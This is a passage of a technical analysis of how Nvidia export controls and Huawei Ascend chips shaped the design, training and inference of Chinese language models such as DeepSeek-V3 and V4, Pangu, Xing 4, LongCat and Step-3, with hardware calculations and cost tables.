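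The University of Virginia's policy analysis *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) calls the reports of 50,000 chips unsubstantiated. It says that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2020, before the controls, and an unknown number of H800s before the US blocked their export to China in October 2023. It also says that V3 ran mainly on A100s, which is probably a mistake. DeepSeek's report contradicts that claim, and the A100 has no FP8 circuits, as the analysis points out, so it could not have provided the faster arithmetic that was a main reason for training in FP8.

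DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. Zhao and colleagues report a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported for pretraining. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) also concludes that the methods could achieve the reported efficiency on H800s, and finds no technical evidence that DeepSeek evaded the controls. Neither analysis can rule out H100s, which perform arithmetic at the same speed. According to the Virginia report, a proper check would require buying H800s and reproducing DeepSeek's software, and even then it would be hard to prove which chips the company had used.

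The design offers some indirect evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. Its engineers planned the routing around links that carried 160 GB per second inside a server, and avoided tensor parallelism because those links were slow. Both choices make more sense if they had H800s than if they had H100s and were hiding it. They could have invented the explanation afterwards, but it would have been an elaborate fabrication, and the company has since published the software it used to exchange data between chips.

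The question is harder to answer for DeepSeek's newer models. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said in a 2026 meeting with investors, the minutes of which were leaked, that the company can "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are accurate, the chips Chinese companies can legally buy are no longer a safe guide to the hardware DeepSeek designs its models for, though the minutes don't show what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024.

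## Models designed for Chinese-made chips

Nvidia's H800 was a slowed-down H100 with the same kinds of circuits and the same software. Chips designed in China have different circuits and software, so if chips affect model design at all, these should affect it more than the H800 did. The best evidence is on Huawei's Ascend series, because Huawei and several other developers have published how they adapted models to it.

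### How Ascend chips differ from Nvidia's

Ascend chips have separate units for matrix and vector arithmetic. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for these chips, describes a core with one matrix unit, called the Cube, and two vector units. The 910B2 chip has 24 such cores. The Cube multiplies matrices very fast but can do little else. The vector units do most of the rest, such as rescaling lists of numbers or collecting numbers from different places in memory. Nvidia's chips also have special circuits for multiplying matrices, but these share a processor unit with more flexible circuits.

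The Cube works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, and a matrix that does not divide evenly into them wastes part of the unit. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's report on its largest model of that year, therefore recommends dimensions that are multiples of 256, which still divide evenly after the developer splits a matrix among several chips.

*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report by the state-owned operator China Telecom on its own models, describes the Ascend 910C as strong in matrix arithmetic but relatively weak in vector speed and memory bandwidth. Every layer of a model includes steps other than matrix multiplication, such as rescaling vectors and routing tokens to experts. During these steps, the Cube, the chip's matrix unit, may sit idle.

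Huawei also says that Ascend's arithmetic speed is high relative to the bandwidth of its memory and its links to other chips, which is true of Nvidia's chips too. At peak speed, the 910C performs about 244 operations for each byte it can read from memory, compared with 295 for the H100. It performs about 1,000 for each byte it can exchange with nearby chips, compared with 1,100 for the H100 and 2,500 for the H800. A design that saves memory bandwidth would therefore suit either company's chips. Ascend's weak vector units are more likely to have an effect on model design that is specific to Ascend.

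Huawei also connects more chips with fast links. Its CloudMatrix384 system, one of its "SuperPoDs", connects 384 chips, while an H800 server holds eight. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, found that when the institute first trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, on such a system, moving tokens to and from experts took only 7.6% of the chips' working time. For V3 on DeepSeek's H800s, this had taken about as long as the calculations.

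Developers also use different software, working with Huawei's CANN instead of CUDA and writing their own routines in a language called AscendC. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) notes that software for running models on Ascend has no compiler that generates missing routines on demand. An operation that Huawei's library does not cover runs in a slower mode until someone writes a routine for it, so unusual design features take more work to try.

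### Huawei's search through 10,000 models

Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters. Huawei used simulation to choose the model's architecture, because training many models of that size would have cost far too much.

The team began with real experiments on models of about 20 billion parameters. For the same amount of arithmetic per token, 256 experts per layer gave better predictions than 64 or 128, while 512 were only slightly better still. The team then took a formula from earlier research on how wide a model of a given depth should be:

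log(width) = 5.039 + 0.0555 × number of layers

With this and other limits, the engineers narrowed the search to about 10,000 model configurations, each with roughly 700 billion parameters. They used a simulator to estimate how fast each would run on Ascend 910B chips, adding up the time for calculation, memory access and communication under different parallel layouts.

Huawei checked the simulator against two real training runs. One training pass took 3.40 seconds for a small model on 128 chips, compared with a simulated 3.03, and 17.20 seconds for the finished Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 chips, compared with a simulated 15.49. The simulator underestimated the time by about 10% in both cases. Huawei argues that an error in the same direction for every model does not change their ranking. That is reasonable for large differences, but some of the best candidates differed by only 4%, and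 two checks are too few to establish that the error was equally large for all of them.

The eight best candidates had between 61 and 70 layers, widths from 6,144 to 7,680, and 240 or 256 experts per layer. Huawei chose 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 256 experts. In simulation, this model's training throughput was nearly 15% higher than an otherwise identical model's with 66 layers. According to Huawei, wide matrices keep the Cube busy, and fewer layers mean less data to read from memory when the model generates text.

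The model's 61 layers also suited its parallel layout. Huawei divided the model into 16 pipeline stages, each with two separate runs of up to two layers, so there was room for 64 layers. Predicting an extra token and calculating the output take about as long as 2.5 layers, which brings the total to about 63.5 and nearly fills that space.

Another of the eight finalists had 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 256 experts, the same figures as DeepSeek-V3. The table compares V3 with the model Huawei built.

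| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia H800 | Huawei Ascend |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width | 7,168 | 7,680 |
| Experts per layer, apart from the shared one | 256 | 256 |
| Experts the router picks per token | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden units per expert | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Tensor parallelism in training | None | Across 8 chips |
| Chips that share a layer's experts | 64 | 32 |

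Huawei's paper cites V3, and all eight finalists had V3's attention method, number of heads, expert size and single shared expert. The similarity between the two models is therefore not evidence that independent searches on different chips arrived at the same best design. The simulation could show which variation on this design ran fastest on Ascend, but not whether a very different design would have suited Ascend better.

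Within those limits, Ascend's influence on the structure looks small. The model is 7% wider than V3. Both widths are multiples of 256, so V3 meets Huawei's rule for the Cube even though DeepSeek designed it for an Nvidia chip. Both models are also much wider than the roughly 4,600 that the formula gives for 61 layers, so a preference for wide, shallow models is not unique to Ascend.

The DeepSeek and Huawei models differ more in how they are divided among chips than in architecture. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's slow links, while Huawei used it to split matrices across eight chips. The models are too similar to explain this difference. Software and the engineers' habits may have played a part, but the difference fits the evidence from V3, in which the links between chips also affected the layout much more than the architecture.

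Huawei also decided not to give each expert a fixed capacity for tokens, a design that Google used for its TPUs and that speeds up training. With capacity set at one and a half times the average load, the 718-billion-parameter model would have dropped about 8% of its tokens, and tests on the 20-billion-parameter model showed worse predictions. Huawei kept every token and moved experts between chips to balance the work.

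The improvement in training speed came mostly from software. Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for the model's own calculations, was 18.9% in a baseline run on about 4,000 chips. It rose to 30.0% on about 6,000 chips after the engineers improved how the chips exchanged data, used memory and shared the experts' work. At that speed, 1.46 million tokens per second, training on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 117 days, compared with the 54 days DeepSeek needed with 2,048 H800s.

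### The same load for every chip

Huawei's smaller Pangu Pro MoE, with 72 billion parameters, has a more unusual structure. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) addresses a common problem with mixtures of experts: some experts receive more tokens than others, so the chip holding the busiest experts finishes last while the other chips wait.

Suppose a layer has 24 experts on four chips, six on each, and the router picks eight for every token. An ordinary router takes the eight with the highest scores, wherever they are. In Huawei's example, four of those eight are on one chip and none are on another. Huawei's router instead treats each chip's six experts as a group and takes the two highest-scoring experts from each. Every chip then runs two experts per token, whatever the text.

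Huawei measures the problem with an imbalance score:

imbalance = (calculations on the busiest chip − calculations on the least busy chip) ÷ number of tokens

For the single token in the example, this is 4 with the ordinary router and always 0 with grouped routing. Huawei also simulated random choices for 16 tokens, with 64 experts on eight chips, and found that some imbalance was almost certain. The differences tend to even out over larger batches, so grouped routing helps most when a system generates text for few users at a time.

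The drawback of grouping is that it limits which experts can be used together. There are 735,471 ways to pick eight experts from 24, but only 50,625 if two must come from each of four groups of six. The finished model has 64 experts in eight groups and picks one from each, which allows 0.4% of the combinations an ordinary router could use. If the two most suitable experts for a token are in the same group, the model can use only one of them.

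DeepSeek-V3's limit of four servers per token also restricts the router, but it does so to reduce traffic, by keeping a token's experts close together. The limit doesn't balance the load, since the router could send many tokens to the same four servers. Grouped routing balances the load by spreading each token's experts over every group. If DeepSeek had made each of its eight servers a group, every token would have gone to all eight, and traffic between servers would have been at least twice as high as under the limit. Grouped routing makes sense when waiting for the busiest chip adds more delay than moving data.

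That can happen on any maker's chips, and the routing rule is unrelated to the Cube or the vector units. Huawei did not use the rule in Pangu Ultra MoE, which it built for the same family of chips. Grouped routing therefore looks like a response to a general problem rather than one specific to Ascend.

Ascend is more likely to have influenced the model's dimensions. Huawei simulated models with 40 to 64 layers and widths of 4,096 to 8,192 on two Ascend systems, and chose 48 layers and a width of 5,120. However, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads. If Huawei started from that model's parameters, as critics claim, Alibaba had already chosen these dimensions.

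### Larger models in 2026

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported on 17 June 2026 that nobody was known to have pretrained a top Chinese model on Chinese chips. On 30 June, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which was pretrained on Chinese chips. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares it in size to DeepSeek's latest flagship. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. These figures imply about 10²⁵ training operations, roughly a quarter of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

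Meituan describes its hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip built for one purpose). *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the cluster had 50,000 Chinese accelerators and that Meituan's engineers dealt with faults in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between Ascend chips. Meituan therefore almost certainly used Ascend chips, but the exact model is less certain. xyzlabs notes in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that outsiders inferred the 910C from details such as memory size, and that neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

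According to 杨, training steadily processed over a trillion tokens per day. If 50,000 910Cs were running, a trillion tokens a day would be only about 9% of their peak speed. Utilisation was higher if Meituan used fewer chips at a time or trained much faster than a trillion tokens a day. Still, the figures suggest Meituan made up for low efficiency with a very large number of chips.

LongCat-2.0's attention method does suit Ascend. It reads only selected parts of the earlier text, which are normally scattered through memory. Meituan changed the selection so that the chip reads more of them in sequence, and during inference the model uses each selection for two layers. *SLAI T-Rex* shows why this would help. When the institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend, routines for the model's sparse attention took about a quarter of the computing time. The chips spent most of that time moving scattered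 data, with the vector circuits busy only about 9.5% of the time. But reading memory in sequence is faster on GPUs too, and Meituan supports LongCat-2.0 on both. No comparison shows that the company would have chosen differently with Nvidia chips.

*美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* (王) reports that Meituan began adapting its software to Chinese chips in 2023, when access to advanced foreign GPUs was limited.

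China Telecom's Xing 4 is the clearest case of developers changing a model's structure for Ascend and explaining why. The largest version described in *TeleChat to Xing4* has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and the company pretrained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. In early December 2026, the company released Xing4.1-Preview, which is the same size and was also trained on 8,192 910Cs, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

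The engineers compared two shapes for this model. One had 60 layers, with 1,536 hidden units in each expert and six experts per token. The other had 45 layers, with 2,048 hidden units in each expert and eight experts per token. Both had 256 experts per layer and the same total number of expert parameters. The shallower model trained about 10% faster, processed prompts 20% faster and generated text 11% faster.

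The engineers attribute this to steps that every layer repeats regardless of its width, such as rescaling vectors, routing tokens and selecting earlier text. With fewer layers, the chip spends less time on those steps and more on large matrix multiplications in the Cube. The engineers cite the chip as a reason for the design, and using fewer layers does relieve a real shortage on it. But fewer layers also speed up generation on Nvidia chips, so without the same comparison on an Nvidia chip, it is hard to tell how much of the choice is due to Ascend. The engineers also say the shallower model is equally good, but the comparison covers only speed.

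The parallel layout depends more clearly on the hardware. With four pipeline stages and eight batches of text, chips would be idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27%. China Telecom avoided this by not using pipeline stages. Each chip stores part of the parameters and fetches the rest from other chips in the same SuperPoD, one layer at a time. The chips exchange a lot of data this way, which the fast links inside a SuperPoD can handle. In a test on 1,024 chips, this layout shortened a training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8.

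China Telecom nevertheless adopted a feature that fits its chips badly. Xing 4 uses DeepSeek's earlier version of sparse attention, in which a small network selects the text to read. With texts of 256,000 tokens, running and training this network took 60 of the 115 milliseconds that the chips needed for one layer's forward pass. But in simulations the model processed prompts of this length 2.7 times as fast as it would have without sparse attention. It would be 4.7 times as fast if several layers shared a selection, an idea the engineers take from Zhipu AI. China Telecom used sparse attention because it needed to handle long texts, though the chip influenced how it adapted the feature.

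Other reports give less detail about design. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has confirmed pretraining its open-weight Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, but they don't give the type of chip or the size of the models. Shen's examples of models trained on Chinese chips include Zhipu AI's GLM-Image, which is an image generator rather than a language model. Zhipu adapted its language model GLM-5 to run on seven families of Chinese chips, but running a finished model on a chip is much easier than training it there.

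Some developers use Chinese chips from makers other than Huawei. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 Hygon K100 chips. The K100's software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, but the developers still needed help from the server maker Sugon to adapt their programs. A model with dimensions chosen for Ascend's Cube might not suit the K100.

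### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4

Reports disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. In February 2026, two months before the release, a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced chip, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to claim it had used Huawei's chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. After the release, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

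The details in Tom's Hardware are mostly about running DeepSeek's V4 after training. Huawei announced that its chips could run V4 from the day of its release, and DeepSeek said prices could fall once Huawei made more Ascend 950 chips. Neither statement shows which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

DeepSeek's V4 technical report suggests that the model was trained on Nvidia chips. Its description of training explains how routines add up results separately for each "SM", Nvidia's name for a processor unit, and how the engineers replaced Nvidia's own library for multiplying matrices. The engineers also checked that new routines could match the results of handwritten CUDA programs bit for bit. They tested the method for exchanging data with the model's expert subnetworks on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the speeds they report are for running the model rather than training it, and the version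 they published is for CUDA.

Two other pieces of evidence fit this. In June, about two months after V4's release, Shen wrote that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. When the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute first trained V4-Pro on Ascend using published software, it reached only 11.67% of the chips' peak speed. DeepSeek could have had much better private software, but with public tools, training V4 on Ascend was far from efficient.

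DeepSeek most likely pretrained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and prepared it to run on Huawei's as well. The claim that the Nvidia chips were Blackwells is unproven. The official who made it was anonymous and offered no public evidence, and DeepSeek's use of CUDA is also consistent with older Nvidia chips that it could have bought legally.

V4 can still have features that suit Ascend. DeepSeek's engineers calculate how fast the links between chips must be for the exchange with experts to take no longer than the experts' calculations. For each token and expert, V4-Pro performs 6 × *h* × *d* operations and moves 3 × *h* bytes, where *h* is the model's width and *d* is the number of hidden units in an expert, 3,072. The ratio is

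6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip with the 910C's arithmetic speed would therefore need links of about 127 GB per second, far less than the 910C has. V4's experts would suit any chip with reasonably fast links, not just Huawei's.

### Retraining V4 on Ascend

Part of the confusion may come from a separate project. On 5 June 2026, a research team that included Huawei said it had completed post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. According to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), the team used at least 1,000 chips and adjusted all of the model's parameters. The team's other members were the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and a research institute for big data.

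The institute's report, *SLAI T-Rex*, describes training DeepSeek's V4 to solve operations research problems, such as planning deliveries or schedules. The larger V4 model's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The team started from the model DeepSeek had already released, so the project is not evidence about how DeepSeek trained it.

The engineers also raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22% by rearranging the parallel layout, coordinating the Ascend chips better with the servers' ordinary processors, and rewriting slow routines with the help of an AI agent. They changed the software around V4 but not the model's structure, because changing the structure would have meant pretraining it again. The project shows that engineers can nearly triple the speed of an unsuitable design on Ascend without redesigning it, which weakens the case that a developer with Ascend chips has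 to choose a special structure.

### Faults and missing software

Even running a finished model on Ascend can take a lot of work. Yu describes using the smaller version of V4 on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips, both to grade other models' answers and as part of a system that analyses medical images. The server used a version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which needed twelve changes to its source code before both systems worked properly.

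Some faults stopped the program, while others corrupted results without warning. V4 passes several parallel streams of numbers from layer to layer. When Yu divided the model between two pipeline stages, the software merged these streams at the boundary and then made identical copies of the result, so the model lost information. Yu also had to turn off several features that speed up generation. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes failed with low-level errors that forced a restart.

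The software was least mature for the features that set V4 apart, including its sparse attention, its parallel streams and its method of predicting several tokens. Yu explains that combinations of features that are routine on Nvidia chips were still untested on Ascend. This could give developers on Ascend a reason to choose components that someone else has already adapted. It may be one reason why Pangu Ultra MoE and Xing 4 borrow so much from DeepSeek, although both would also have borrowed methods because they worked.

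Faults matter more in training, where an unnoticed error can spread through the whole model. Meituan wrote routines that give identical results every time, so that its engineers could spot hardware errors, and it cut the average daily failure rate by over 70%, according to 杨. The model card says that Meituan never had to return to an earlier version of the model during training. Meituan achieved this reliability through engineering and did not need a different kind of model.

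Yu's experience comes from a single server in mid-2026, and the software is improving. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend. Chi and Xu report that DeepInfer produced 138 tokens per second for a single user, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens. They also report that FlagOS, software from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, can adapt a new model to 12 different chips within a day. If such fast adaptation becomes normal, developers will have less reason to build a model around one maker's chips.

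### Model developers and chip design

Developers can also try to change the chips. Huawei and Alibaba can do this in-house, since each develops models and designs chips. In the V4 report, DeepSeek's engineers argue that once a chip has enough bandwidth to hide V4's expert traffic, chipmakers should use its space for something other than faster links. They also want chips with enough power to calculate, read memory and exchange data at full speed at the same time.

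One of DeepSeek's proposals would change the model by replacing a function that V4 applies between an expert's matrix multiplications. The function involves exponentials and divisions, which can hold up the circuits that multiply matrices. DeepSeek suggests a simpler function without either. On Ascend, this would relieve the vector units, where the chip is weakest. But DeepSeek proposes the change for future hardware in general, and it would save time on Nvidia's chips too.

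## Designs that save computing power and memory

A design that works around a particular chip's weakness, such as the H800's slow links or Ascend's weak vector units, loses its advantage on chips without that weakness. A design that does more with each operation or byte of memory is useful on any chip, and it benefits companies with plenty of chips as well as those with too few. An efficient design is therefore weak evidence that its builder was short of computing power.

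A chip shortage can affect a model's design in a more specific way if a company that can't get enough of the best chip uses several kinds instead. The company then needs a model that runs reasonably well on all of them. Three Chinese companies, StepFun, Ant Group and MiniMax, have described designing or training models for a mix of chips.

### Choosing which earlier text to read

Standard attention reads the whole cache for every new token, while sparse attention reads only a selection. In DeepSeek's V3.2 model, a small network called an indexer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the newest one, and attention then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token text, attention skips more than 98% of the tokens.

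*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training the indexer in two stages. Developers first take a model with full attention, freeze everything except the indexer, and train the indexer to predict how much weight full attention would give each token. They then switch to sparse attention and train the indexer and the model together.

Scoring a token takes much less computation than applying full attention to it, but the indexer still has to score every earlier token. Zan and colleagues at Meituan timed the indexer on their company's accelerators and found that its share of an attention layer's time rose from 26% with 4,000 tokens of earlier text to 90% with a million.

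Reading the selected tokens was also inefficient because of how these chips fetch data from memory. A core can have about 50 requests of 512 bytes each in progress at once. The entry for one selected token is 1,152 bytes, so it needs three requests and wastes a quarter of the data they fetch. With the entries scattered through memory, the core reached only about 4.5% of its peak memory bandwidth. Memory access can therefore still limit a chip's speed even when sparse attention avoids nearly all the reading.

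DeepSeek-V4 reduces the number of entries before it selects any. It alternates between two kinds of attention layer. In the larger version, V4-Pro, the first kind works like this for a text of a million tokens:

1. It compresses every four tokens into one cache entry of 512 numbers, using a weighted average with learned weights. Each average also draws on the previous four tokens, so that neighbouring entries overlap.
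2. The indexer scores the resulting 250,000 entries.
3. The layer reads the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.
4. It also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most.

The second kind of layer compresses every 128 tokens into one entry. This leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough for the layer to read them all without an indexer. Like the first kind, it also adds the latest 128 tokens. Roughly, one layer reads a few passages in detail and the next reads the whole text in less detail.

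According to the V4 technical report, V4-Pro at one million tokens of context needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache, even though it has 49 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion. A rough calculation gives a similar cache figure. A layer of the first kind stores 512 ÷ 4 = 128 numbers per token of text, and a layer of the second kind stores 512 ÷ 128 = 4. The average is 66, which is 11% of the 576 that V3.2 stores, before counting the indexer's own entries and differences in number format. Much of the saving in arithmetic comes from the indexer, which has a quarter as many entries to score and works in only about half the layers.

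All of this would help a company with too few chips, but DeepSeek gives other reasons in its introduction to V4: models that reason at length before answering, long tasks for AI agents, and analysis across many documents. Hugging Face explains that agents need a small cache because every result from a tool stays in the text, and the model has to take account of it for each later token. An American company building agents would have the same problem.

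Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, also see a smaller cache as the main motive for V4's attention method, and say that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips. They document that Huawei had well-optimised software for V4 on release day, which suggests that the companies cooperated early. This doesn't show that DeepSeek would have chosen a different attention method without Ascend. A design that saves memory is useful on the best chips too. In their tests, V4 was cheapest to run on Nvidia's GB300 system, at about $0.16 per million output tokens when each user received 50 tokens a second.

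### How fast V4's links need to be

V4's experts offer a way to distinguish a general saving from a response to slow links. DeepSeek compares the 6*hd* operations an expert performs with the 3*h* bytes sent to and from it, where *h* is the number of values sent and *d* is the number of hidden units in the expert. The expert multiplies by three matrices at two operations per parameter, and each value takes one byte on the way there and two on the way back. The ratio is therefore 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro. The transfers can finish during the calculations as long as a chip performs no more than that many operations in the time its links take to move a byte.

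The following comparison is an independent calculation, not DeepSeek's. The H100 and the H800 both have a peak FP8 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, so either would need links of 322 GB per second. The relevant link speed is in one direction, because each chip sends out its own tokens while it returns results for other chips' tokens. The H100's links within a server meet this requirement at 450 GB per second each way, but the H800's carry only 200 GB per second.

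The calculation that makes V4-Pro look like a poor fit for the H800 is idealised. It assumes that the chips calculate at peak speed, that the links reach their nominal speed with no delays, and that every expert is on another chip in the same server. At half the peak arithmetic speed, the experts would need only 161 GB per second, about what DeepSeek achieved on its H800s. If DeepSeek spread V4's experts over several servers, as it did with V3's, much of the traffic would cross the network between servers. At 50 GB per second, that network could keep up with only 16% of peak arithmetic speed on either chip. The H800's slower links within a server would then matter much less than the network speed, which is the same for both chips.

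V3's experts have 2,048 hidden units, so they perform 4,096 operations per byte transferred and would need links of 483 GB per second to run at peak speed, more than even an H100 has. The wider experts in V4-Pro need a third less bandwidth. But DeepSeek kept 2,048 hidden units in the smaller V4-Flash, which suggests that link speed wasn't its main reason for widening the experts in V4-Pro.

### Attention for chips with less arithmetic

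When StepFun released Step-3 in 2025, it argued that attention with a smaller cache can still run inefficiently on some chips. The model has 321 billion parameters, of which 38 billion are active. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) criticises multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's method of compressing the cache, because it saves memory but requires too much arithmetic.

A smaller cache no longer helps if an attention method performs more operations per byte of cache than the chip can perform while reading that byte.

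In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 heads read the same compressed cache entry. Each head uses each number in it twice, once as part of the key and once as part of the value, and each use takes a multiplication and an addition. With one byte per number, that is 4 × 128 = 512 operations per byte. In Step-3's method, multi-matrix factorization attention, 64 heads share one key and one value of 256 numbers each. Each head uses each number once, so there are 2 × 64 = 128 operations per byte. The two caches are almost the same size, with 512 numbers per layer for each token in Step-3 and 576 in V3.

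StepFun used estimated rental prices to calculate what attention would cost on four chips that Chinese companies had. The table gives the results in dollars per million output tokens for texts of 8,000 tokens, assuming the chips reach their peak speeds.

| | Operations per byte | H800 | H20 | A800 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own ratio | | 591 | 74 | 156 | 175 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 512 | $0.054 | $0.128 | $0.114 | $0.113 |
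| Kimi K2 | 256 | $0.051 | $0.065 | $0.057 | $0.057 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | $0.135 | $0.054 | $0.091 | $0.101 |
| Step-3 | 128 | $0.048 | $0.040 | $0.040 | $0.043 |

V3's attention costs more than twice as much on the three weaker chips as on the H800, even though they are much cheaper to rent. Step-3's attention costs slightly less on those chips than on the H800. In measurements, Step-3's attention layer also took 24% less time than V3's on H800s and 65% less on H20s.

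StepFun's criticism applies less to Kimi K2, which also uses MLA but halves the cost on the A800 and the 910B by using 64 heads instead of 128. Most of the problem on those chips therefore came from the number of heads, which agrees with what the GLM-5 and Kimi K2 developers have said about DeepSeek's choice of 128.

Step-3 is nonetheless one of the better examples of chip supply affecting a model's structure. The H100 has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H800, so by StepFun's calculation a company with only H100s would have saved about 11% on attention. With H20s it would have saved 69%. Nvidia limited the H20's arithmetic speed because of the US rules. However, StepFun says its goal was to make generation cheap, and its reasons apply anywhere. It says cheaper generation lets a model reason longer, which improves its answers, and faster generation speeds up reinforcement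 learning.

StepFun also runs attention and the experts on separate groups of chips, so each can use the type that suits it best. At a context length of 8,000 tokens, the cheapest combination was H20s for attention and H800s for the experts. The engineers report 4,039 tokens per second per chip for Step-3 on Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, compared with a published 2,324 for V3. Part of that gap comes from Step-3's smaller size and its use of FP8 for attention. The engineers estimate 2,880 for a version of Step-3 about as large as V3, with attention in BF16.

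StepFun also finds a limit on how much arithmetic a mixture of experts can usefully save. If each token uses very few of the experts, a chip must process a huge number of tokens at once to use its full arithmetic capacity, and moving those tokens takes too long. For a target of 20 tokens per second per user, StepFun calculates that a model of Step-3's width and depth should use at least 5.8% of its experts per token on H800s, but only 0.7% on H20s, which have less arithmetic capacity. Step-3 uses about 8%, and V3 uses 3.5%. DeepSeek gets around the limit by spreading the experts over many servers, but StepFun argues that V3 could have used 14 experts per token instead of eight at little extra cost.

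A design can also suit a chip for training a model but not for running it. StepFun calculates that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE costs less than half as much to train as Step-3, because it has fewer than half as many active parameters. But Pangu costs more to run, even on the Ascend 910B, the chip Huawei designed it for, because its cache is about three times as large.

### Training on five kinds of chip

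Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, had too few good chips for training. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the company's engineers write that many developers faced persistent shortages of high-performance accelerators, which commercial services also needed at busy times. They trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of hardware.

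Ant labels the chips only A to E, but some are recognisable from their specifications. Chip D has the arithmetic speed and memory of an H100 or H800, C matches the A100 and A800, and E is very close to the H20. Ant lists the chips in order of availability, with D fourth and E last.

Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on chip D and about 5.08 million on lower-grade hardware, a saving of 20%. It prices an hour on D at 27.5 yuan, or 0.028 yuan for each trillion operations per second of peak speed. By that measure, chip A is cheaper at 0.019 yuan, but B, C and E all cost more than D. Price could explain why Ant used A, but availability is a better explanation for its use of B and C.

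The estimate for D also seems high. It implies about 231,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, while DeepSeek needed 180,000 on H800s for V3, which has 28% more active parameters. If Ant had matched DeepSeek's efficiency, training on D would have cost roughly 3.9 million yuan, less than on the lower-grade hardware. FP8 training accounts for part of DeepSeek's greater efficiency. Ant showed that a company can train a model of this size mostly without the best chips, but whether this is cheaper depends on how efficiently Ant could have used the best ones.

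Ant says it chose the architecture to suit its computing budget, but the mixture of chips mainly affected how it trained the model. Normally all chips exchange results after every step, so the fastest wait for the slowest. Ant let groups of chips train separately for a while before combining their results, and faster groups could complete more steps in that time. The engineers also had to watch for tiny rounding differences, which add up when training moves from one kind of chip to another.

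Operations that mixtures of experts rely on, such as exchanging tokens between chips, may be missing on some chips or behave differently. Having many kinds of chip therefore favours a simple design that every maker's software can handle, even though a shortage of computing power favours a mixture of experts. Ant chose a mixture of experts and accepted the extra work of running it on different chips.

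### Moving the cache to solid-state drives

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, has changed its attention method within a few models. Its 2025 model, M1, had 70 layers of linear attention and 10 of standard attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of an entry for every token, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. A summary of fixed size can't preserve every detail, so developers usually add some standard attention layers, which can still access every token.

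StepFun's engineers argue that M1's few standard layers can undo much of the saving. These 10 layers add about 41 KB of cache per token, more than the 31 KB for all 61 layers of Step-3. But StepFun counted two bytes per number for M1, following MiniMax's own setup, and one for Step-3. With one byte for both, M1's layers would add only about 20 KB.

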